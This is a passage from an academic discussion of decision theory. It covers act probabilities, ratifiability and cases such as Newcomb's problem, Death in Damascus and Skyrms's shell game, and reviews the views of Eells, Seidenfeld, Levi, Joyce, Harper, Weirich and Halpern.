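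Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses an example by Andy Egan to show how much such information can matter. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing −10 and refraining 0. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to having the lesion and 0.28 to shooting, so shooting has a causal expected utility of 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But the lesion has a probability of 0.75 given shooting and 0.125 given refraining. If the agent notices that they favour shooting and raises the probability of shooting to 0.6, the lesion's probability becomes 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Shooting is then worth 0, the same as refraining.

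Joyce concludes that agents should act only on evaluations that take this information into account. Seidenfeld could respond that an agent who knew their utilities and decision rule should have foreseen the inclination, and should never have given shooting a probability of 0.28. That response is fair for an ideal agent, but it offers no theory for people who find out what they favour by thinking.

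Seidenfeld returned to the defect he had acknowledged in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012), written with Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which concerns personal probabilities for logical and mathematical propositions. In a later talk, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), the three take up Savage's question of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They propose using rates of incoherence, which measure how large a sure loss someone's betting rates permit relative to the size of the bets. For example, someone who raises their probability for the correct digit, 4, from 0.1 to 0.6 reduces the sure loss on a $1 ticket from 90 cents to 40. On this approach, calculation can improve a person's opinions without counting as evidence, which preserves the distinction Seidenfeld drew in 1984.

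Seidenfeld also objected to attaching the statistician R. A. Fisher's name to the example in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. In *Smoking: The Cancer Controversy* (1959), Fisher had questioned whether the available data ruled out a common genetic cause, which did not amount to recommending smoking.

### Knowing that one will choose the best option

Self-knowledge creates a further difficulty for Eells. Suppose agents know their own probabilities and utilities, know which option is best given these, and know that they will choose it. They must then give that option probability 1 and every other option probability 0, which leaves nothing to decide. On the usual ratio definition of P(S | A), V isn't defined for the rejected options. Agents who lack some of this knowledge still have a decision to make, but they may not have the self-knowledge that a metatickle requires.

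Seidenfeld reviewed ways out proposed by Jeffrey, Frederic Schick and Levi. Jeffrey let options have intermediate probabilities during deliberation, with the decision raising one of them to 1. This suits Eells's process, but it does not explain why an agent with complete self-knowledge would be uncertain. Schick held that an agent who still has a choice to make cannot know everything about their own beliefs, desires and rationality. That would remove the metatickle defence's main assumption.

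Levi started from the requirement that every available option remain a serious possibility for the agent. If some of the options are inferior, the agent cannot be certain in advance of choosing rationally. This calls for only a modest doubt about their own rationality, since the agent just has to leave open what they will do while they are still deciding.

Joyce suggests a different resolution, based on when agents become certain of what they will choose. Agents should act on their current evaluations only if they can also be highly confident of doing what those evaluations recommend. They reach this confidence at the end of deliberation, when their attitudes have stopped changing. If only one option then has positive probability, being certain to choose it coincides with judging it best. This removes much of the difficulty for agents who need time to think. But an ideal agent who sees every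 consequence of their attitudes at once has no earlier stage at which to be uncertain.

### The later dispute over act probabilities

Levi later went further and argued that deliberating agents should assign no probabilities to their options. He credited Seidenfeld and Wolfgang Spohn with pushing him to this conclusion, now known as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. In the talk *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2015) counted Seidenfeld among the thesis's supporters.

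Levi's main argument assumes that an agent's probabilities are their fair betting rates. Suppose option a is worth $50 to an agent and option b is worth $20. Someone offers a ticket that pays $10 if the agent chooses a. The agent gains by buying the ticket at any price below $10 and then choosing a, so their betting rate on a is 1. If that rate is their probability, they are certain that they will choose a, and b is not a serious possibility for them. The only options left are those the theory recommends, so it has nothing to exclude.

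A bet on the inferior option gives even stranger results. If a ticket pays $100 when the agent chooses b, buying it for $60 and choosing b yields $60 in all, which is better than the $50 from a. The agent will pay up to $70 for this ticket, a betting rate of 0.7. If the ticket pays only $40, the agent will pay up to $10, a rate of 0.25. Neither rate measures how likely the agent was to choose b before anyone offered the bet. Spohn had raised this kind of difficulty, namely that willingness to bet on an option depends on the option's own value and the net gain from the bet.

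Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), disputed both arguments. Against Levi, he pointed out that an agent who is prepared to take a bet together with an act may not be prepared to take the bet alone, because they may doubt that they will perform the act. Levi answered that the agent controls both the act and the bet, so offering the bet doubles the number of options. If the bet really is separate, the agent is predicting behaviour that is not currently up to them, and Levi had no objection to probabilities then.

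Levi's answer undermines the idea that offering a bet can always measure an act probability. It does not show that no such probability exists, because the bet can change the probability it is meant to measure. Levi himself made his conclusion conditional on equating probabilities with betting rates. He allowed that agents could coherently have act probabilities that are not used to calculate expected utility, but dismissed these as a "useless epiphenomenon".

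Hájek rejected the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and suggested many theoretical roles for act probabilities. Liu and Price quote one of his objections in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). A traveller is choosing between Italy and Iraq, and the traveller's wife will worry if and only if the traveller goes to Iraq. If the traveller can have no probability for going to Iraq, the traveller can have none for the wife's worrying either. Hájek also found it odd that observers could have probabilities for what a person will choose while the person, who usually has better evidence, could not.

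Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common whenever updating takes time. In their example, the detective Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler was guilty, but she has since discovered new evidence and is still working out what it means. Reporting her confidence as still 75% would be misleading, but she doesn't yet have a new figure. Her opinion about anything that depends on the butler's guilt is suspended too. A deliberating agent may similarly be between opinions about what they will do.

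The comparison makes the gaps less alarming, but it does not show that there must be a gap. Marple could keep the old figure as a provisional estimate, and so could an agent who has to buy travel insurance before choosing a destination. Liu and Price accept that a broad enough meaning of "credence", or degree of belief, would allow this, and they regard part of the dispute as terminological. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, they argue similarly that Joyce and Levi disagree largely about whether an agent's intentions should be called beliefs.

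However, some of the disagreement concerns how act probabilities should affect other opinions. In the shooting example, Joyce compares two ways of revising them. One holds fixed the probability of the lesion given each act, and deliberation ends with a 0.6 probability of shooting. The other holds fixed the probability of shooting given the presence or absence of the lesion, and deliberation ends with a 0.4 probability of shooting. Joyce leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument against the first. In both, the lesion remains 62.5 percentage points more probable given shooting than given refraining. Eells needed deliberation to remove this correlation, and accepting act probabilities does not give him that result.

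Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis more broadly, as the claim that it is irrational for deliberating agents to consider evidence or predictions about what they are likely to do. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on such predictions having exact probabilities. Hieronymi (2026), in the draft *Prediction and Decision*, notes that much of the discussion has concerned unhappy cases, such as a professor who expects to procrastinate and so not to write a review. She turns to happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Seidenfeld's self-knowing agent is an extreme example of a happy case. In ordinary life, such a prediction seems compatible with deciding, because a person who expects to keep a promise can still reconsider if the reasons change.

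How the thesis bears on Newcomb's problem depends on how one describes the predictor. If the 99% figure is the probability of an *act* given a forecast, calculating V also requires probabilities for the forecasts, and together these figures imply probabilities for the acts. If the forecasts are equally likely, for instance, the probability of one-boxing is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Levi therefore denied that the problem is a proper decision problem in which causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals.

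But if the description supplies the probability of each forecast given each act, the agent can calculate V without any act probabilities. Levi accepted versions of expected utility theory that take such conditional probabilities as basic, and Seidenfeld's defence of one-boxing requires only these. A causal theorist who assigns a definite probability p to the million being in the box, and accepts the same 99% figures, is committed to a probability of (p − 0.01)/0.98 for one-boxing. They can avoid this in Newcomb's problem by leaving p unspecified, because two-boxing is better for every p, but not in the shooting example, where the causal recommendation depends on whether the probability of the lesion is above one half.

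## Harper: causal decision theory with ratifiable choices

In the shooting example, shooting has the higher causal utility only while the agent is not too sure that they will shoot. Harper wanted causal decision theory to exclude acts that look worse than an alternative as soon as the agent settles on them. To exclude them, he used ratifiability, a condition Jeffrey had introduced to keep causation out of decision theory.

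### Jeffrey's idea and van Fraassen's prisoners

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey advised agents to choose for the person they expect to be once they have chosen. He called an option ratifiable if it is at least as desirable as every other option, supposing the agent finally chooses it. This requires distinguishing a decision from the act that carries it out. In Sobel's formal version, the agent supposes that they have decided to do A and compares V for actually doing A with V for doing something else instead.

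For the two like-minded prisoners, V is close to −4 for confessing and −1 for not confessing. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. If a prisoner has decided to confess, the other has probably decided the same. Provided that a slip between decision and act would reveal nothing about the other prisoner, V is then about −4 for confessing and −10 for failing to confess. If the prisoner has instead decided not to confess, the other will probably stay silent too, and confessing after all is still better, with a V of about 0 rather than −1. Only confessing is ratifiable, so the evidential theory yields the dominant act without reference to causes.

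Van Fraassen's variant, which Armendt later used against Eells, blocks this reasoning by making the slips correlated. If a prisoner supposes that they have decided to confess, failing to confess now looks better, at −1 rather than −4. Not confessing is therefore ratifiable, and confessing no longer is. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoners should confess. He had endorsed ratifiability as a solution in 1981 but, by Sobel's account, changed his mind while finishing the 1983 edition.

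Sobel found van Fraassen's variant hard to believe, because a change of mind does not count as a slip, and a stroke or a secretly administered drug would hardly affect both prisoners in the same way. He thought the popcorn problem was a better objection. If the filmgoer decides to stay but goes anyway, the likely explanation is the hidden signal, which means that there is popcorn. Given a decision to stay, then, going looks better, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is ratifiable, because a decision to go already indicates popcorn, and a slip such as sudden illness would not change that. Jeffrey's test therefore excludes staying, which Sobel considered the only sensible act.

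### Harper's causal test

Harper's version does not depend on what a slip would indicate. The agent assumes that they choose A, revises the probabilities of the states accordingly, and then keeps those probabilities fixed while evaluating every alternative. The utility of an alternative A' on the assumption that the agent chooses A is

U_A(A') = Σ P(S | A) · u(A', S).

Harper (1986) defines an act A as ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as great as U_A(A') for every A'. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Skyrms treats the symposium paper's definition as equivalent, given reasonable truth conditions for the conditionals in it. He also points out that U_A(A) equals V(A), so A is ratifiable if its evidential value is at least as high as the causal utility each alternative would have for someone certain of doing A.

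The formula combines two kinds of supposition. Supposing that the agent chooses A can change the agent's opinion about which state obtains, but switching from A to A' cannot change the state itself. Harper compared this with ordinary reasoning in games, where a player asks what an opponent who expects a certain move will do, and then whether a different move would do better against that response.

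For Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the figures are:

| Assumed choice | Utility of one box | Utility of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing passes the ratifiability test and one-boxing fails it, because two-boxing dominates. Van Fraassen's prisoners should likewise confess, because a prisoner who assumes that they confess gets −4 for confessing and −10 for not confessing.

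The test alone does not determine which act to choose when several pass. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, interprets Harper's symposium paper as recommending that an agent discard every unratifiable option and choose, from the rest, one with the highest causal expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. Harper argued that ratifiability should override the ordinary causal formula because committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

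Under the rule, an agent tests whether an act is ratifiable using the probability of each state given each act. If these conditional probabilities are taken as basic, the agent can have them without assigning probabilities to acts. To choose among the ratifiable acts, the agent uses final unconditional probabilities for the states. Where acts are evidence about states, these unconditional probabilities depend on how likely the agent then thinks each act is, so those who reject act probabilities have a reason to object to this part of the rule.

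The final probabilities make no difference in Newcomb's problem, where only one act is ratifiable, but they determine the choice in the popcorn problem. With the earlier figures, if the filmgoer assumes they will go, going has an expected utility of 8 and staying −4.5. If they assume they will stay, staying has an expected utility of about −0.05 and going −9.8, so both acts are ratifiable. If the filmgoer still puts the chance of popcorn at 2.8% at the end of deliberation, staying has the higher expected utility, −0.14 against −9.44, as Sobel wanted. If deliberation has raised that chance above 40%, the rule favours going.

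Skyrms proved a result that explains some of the appeal of ratifiability. Suppose an agent knows that they will get some information, perhaps just by thinking, and will then choose an act with the highest causal utility. Suppose they also know what they would choose after each possible finding. This agent must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. If A would be best after each of several findings, it is also best given only that one of those findings will occur, which is all the agent learns from "I will do A". In Newcomb's problem, this agent is certain of two-boxing from the start, so V for one-boxing is undefined on the ratio definition. This is another form of Seidenfeld's difficulty about self-knowledge. It is worse in problems without a ratifiable act, where no agent can consistently have all this self-knowledge.

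### Death in Damascus and mixed strategies

Gibbard and Harper introduced Death in Damascus, a problem with no ratifiable act, in their 1978 paper. In Harper's 1986 version, meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0. If Death's prediction is certain to be right, a traveller who assumes that they will stay in Damascus expects −100 from staying and 0 from fleeing to Aleppo. If they instead assume that they will flee, they expect −100 from fleeing and 0 from staying. Neither act is ratifiable because assuming either one makes the other better.

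Harper's solution is a mixed strategy, such as tossing a fair coin to decide. Assuming the traveller tosses the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying, fleeing and tossing are then all worth −50. No alternative is better than tossing, so tossing is ratifiable.

This requires Death to foresee which mixture the traveller adopts but not how the coin lands. If Death could foresee that too, he would wait wherever the coin sent the traveller, and tossing would be worth −100. Harper stated the assumption explicitly and applied it to "internal" chance devices as well as coins. Someone who leans towards staying finds that fleeing looks better, and vice versa, so deliberation of the kind Skyrms modelled ends with each act at a probability of one half. Harper argued that an ideal reasoner stuck at that point has become a chance device, and would carry out the even mixture if forced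 to choose. This claim is harder to accept than the assumption about coins, because a person may break ties by a habit that a good predictor could detect.

Whether a mixture is ratifiable also depends on the probabilities given that mixture. Suppose that staying adds 5, whether or not the traveller survives, because they can visit their mother. The evidential theory then recommends staying, which it values at −95, over fleeing, which it values at −100. Harper replied that the even mixture is still best, since its expected value is −47.5 wherever Death goes. But it is ratifiable only if the traveller who adopts it puts the chance that Death is in Damascus at 52.5%. At 50%, staying would be worth −45 and fleeing −50, so staying outright would be better than the even mixture. If the chance that Death is in Damascus equals the traveller's chance of staying, the ratifiable mixture is to stay with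 probability 0.525.

Harper used the same method against Reed Richter, who had argued that unstable choices support the evidential theory. In Richter's example, two partners expect to choose alike. Each gets 10 if both choose the first option, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose the second. Richter thought the first option was obviously right, but it is not ratifiable, because a person whose partner chose it would get 100 by switching. Harper observed that choosing the first option with a probability of about 0.924 is ratifiable if one expects the partner to use the same probability. This gives an expected utility of 16.8, which is better than the sure 10 from the choice Richter recommended.

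Harper thought the need for mixtures was no more a defect in decision theory than in game theory, where many games have no equilibrium without them. In a mixed equilibrium, a player usually has other strategies that would do just as well. The mixed choice can still be ratifiable, because ratifiability requires only that no alternative be better.

### The shell game

Skyrms devised a harder case for the requirement, in which there is a ratifiable act but hardly anyone would want to choose it. An agent picks one of three shells and keeps the money under it. A very good predictor has placed the money according to this table.

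| | Forecast: shell 1 | Forecast: shell 2 | Forecast: shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Pick shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Pick shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

An agent who assumes they pick shell 2 expects $10 from it and $100 from shell 3. One who assumes they pick shell 3 expects $20 from it and $200 from shell 2, so neither choice is ratifiable. Shell 1 is ratifiable because the other two shells are empty if the predictor foresaw that the agent would pick it. Without mixtures, Harper's rule therefore requires the agent to take ten cents, although people who pick shell 3 reliably leave with $20.

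With mixtures, the agent can pick shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. If the forecasts then have the same probabilities, shell 2 is worth 2/3 × $10 + 1/3 × $200 = $73.33, and shell 3 is worth 2/3 × $100 + 1/3 × $20 = $73.33. Shell 1 is worth nothing, so the mixture is ratifiable. The rule selects the mixture over shell 1 unless the agent finishes deliberating more than 99% sure that the predictor forecast shell 1. In that unusual case, the rule still selects shell 1, which pays ten cents.

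### Weirich's objections

Weirich agreed with Harper that expected utility should be causal and that ratifiability matters, but thought Harper's rule was a bad way to choose among ratifiable acts. He used Skyrms's example of the Nice Demon, a predictor who rewards people for doing what he forecast. Act A pays 1 if he forecast A, act B pays 2 if he forecast B, and a mismatch pays nothing. Both acts are ratifiable. Let p be the agent's final probability that he forecast A. Then U(A) is p and U(B) is 2 × (1 − p), so Harper's rule recommends A whenever p is above 2/3. Weirich considered B the rational choice, because an agent who decided on B would be certain of getting 2.

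He thought the problem was that the utilities at the last moment of deliberation are out of date once the agent has decided, because they leave out the information that the decision provides. He accepted that Harper's rule might be plausible for agents who need time to think, but his own idealised agents think instantly.

The obvious repair is to rank ratifiable acts by V, the utility each would have once chosen. This selects B in the Nice Demon. In the popcorn problem, however, it gives 8 for going and −0.05 for staying, and so recommends going for popcorn that has almost certainly sold out. Anyone who shares both Weirich's judgement about the demon and Sobel's about the popcorn needs to explain why the evidence a decision provides should count in one case but not the other. Harper's use of final probabilities at least treats the two alike.

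Skyrms drew a different lesson from the Nice Demon, which also bears on Eells. Suppose the agent remains certain throughout deliberation that the forecast matches the act. V is then always 1 for A and 2 for B. If the agent nevertheless ends up certain of doing A, U is 1 for A and 0 for B. The two theories still disagree about B, however close the agent comes to certainty. Skyrms used this case to prove that no coherent model of deliberation in which conditional probabilities change continuously can make V and U converge from every starting point. He allowed that a defender of the programme might exclude such starting points for certain kinds of rational agent.

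Weirich also objected that randomising may be impossible or heavily penalised. Harper's rule then gives no advice in Death in Damascus and bad advice in the shell game. According to Weirich, Harper answered in the symposium paper that such cases are pathological and a decision rule need not cover them. In 1986 Harper said he had "no qualms" about causal theory making no recommendation where no act is ratifiable. But that statement does not cover the shell game without mixtures, where shell 1 is ratifiable and the rule does make a recommendation.

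Weirich's own rule discards an option only if, assuming the agent chooses it, some alternative would be better and no chain of further improvements leads from that alternative back to the option. The agent then takes the remaining option that would be best once chosen. The rule discards one-boxing, because two-boxing would be better and nothing leads back from it. In the shell game, shells 2 and 3 lead to each other, so both survive, and the agent takes shell 3 for $20. In the three-act problem from the discussion of Eells, A would beat C, but C would in turn beat A, so C survives. With a perfect predictor, C yields 4 once chosen and B yields 3, so the rule recommends C, but Eells and Harper both thought the answer was B. Weirich noted Eells's contrary judgement about a similar problem but gave more weight to the shell game.

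### When no ratifiable act exists

In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) showed that a ratifiable act always exists if there are finitely many states and pure acts, randomising does not itself reduce the agent's utility, and the probabilities of the states given a mixture of acts are the corresponding average of their probabilities given the pure acts. His argument is much like John Nash's proof that games have equilibria.

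Either condition can fail. In Halpern's example, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose. If it expects the agent to randomise, it puts the money in the red box. An agent who assumes they will randomise would do better to take red, one who assumes red would do better to take blue, and one who assumes blue would do better to take red. No option is ratifiable, even though randomising is free. Halpern also doubted that a charge for randomising is pathological, since randomising takes mental effort.

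The shooting example fails the second condition for a more ordinary reason. Joyce points out that if a random device determines whether the agent shoots, using it need not be evidence about the brain lesion. The lesion's probability then stays at 0.3, so shooting is worth 4, refraining is worth 0, and any mixture is worth something in between. Shooting outright is therefore better than every mixture, but it is not ratifiable either.

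In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz explores a way to make mixtures available more often. He suggests that if an agent's options are strictly the decisions they could make, then states of indecision might count as options too, and these behave like mixtures. Someone facing Death in Damascus would always have the ratifiable option of remaining evenly undecided. This develops Harper's idea of the reasoner as a chance device. Schwarz is not fully convinced, because a predictor could punish indecision as easily as coin-tossing.

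### Whether a rational choice must be ratifiable

Joyce rejects the requirement that choices be ratifiable. Once deliberation has settled, he lets the agent choose any act with the highest causal utility. In the shooting example, both acts then have a causal utility of 0, so the agent may shoot or refrain, although they would regret either choice once certain of it. Halpern agrees that such regret does not show that the choice was wrong. Joyce's view gives advice in cases where Harper's rule gives none, but it also permits acts that the agent knows will soon look mistaken.

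Eells and Harper returned to the subject in a joint 1991 paper that PhilArchive lists as *Ratifiability, game theory, and the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under this principle, adding an option should not change which of the original options an agent ought to choose. Harper's rule can violate it. In the three-act problem without mixtures, suppose the agent's final probability for a forecast of C is 0.45. If only B and C are available, both are ratifiable and the rule selects C, which is worth 2.9 against 2.55 for B. Adding A makes C unratifiable, so the rule selects B, even though it does not recommend A. A defender can reply that A is relevant because it changes how an agent who has settled on C evaluates that choice. Allowing mixtures causes a different problem. An even mixture of A and C is ratifiable and is worth 2.85 at 0.45, so the rule no longer selects B,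 the answer Harper wanted.

Newer work looks at what an agent loses through instability. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance", in which the agent also bets on whether the predictor was right. An agent who applies causal decision theory with foresight ends up betting that the predictor was right and taking either one box or two. Either way, another available strategy would have paid $50 more whatever the forecast. Ahmed argued that the criticism "You could have done better" therefore does not distinguish evidential from causal decision theory. The 2026 paper adds that the causal utilities of the strategies are unstable, a difficulty that Ahmed's discussion left out.

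*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes a related objection to the procedure that Joyce defended in 2012. A traveller in Damascus deliberates until both cities look equally good, and so believes they have at least an even chance of surviving whichever they pick. Someone then offers them, for a trivial price, a random coin that Death cannot predict. The traveller sees no reason to buy it. But if Death can predict how they would choose without the coin, they will almost certainly die unless they buy it, which would give them an even chance of surviving.

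Harper's assumption that Death cannot foresee the outcome of an internal chance device would remove this objection, since the traveller would already be as unpredictable as the coin. Without that assumption, his rule does not help the traveller either. If the traveller buys the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so staying without it would offer the same chance of survival and save the price. Buying the coin is therefore not ratifiable, and neither is staying or fleeing.
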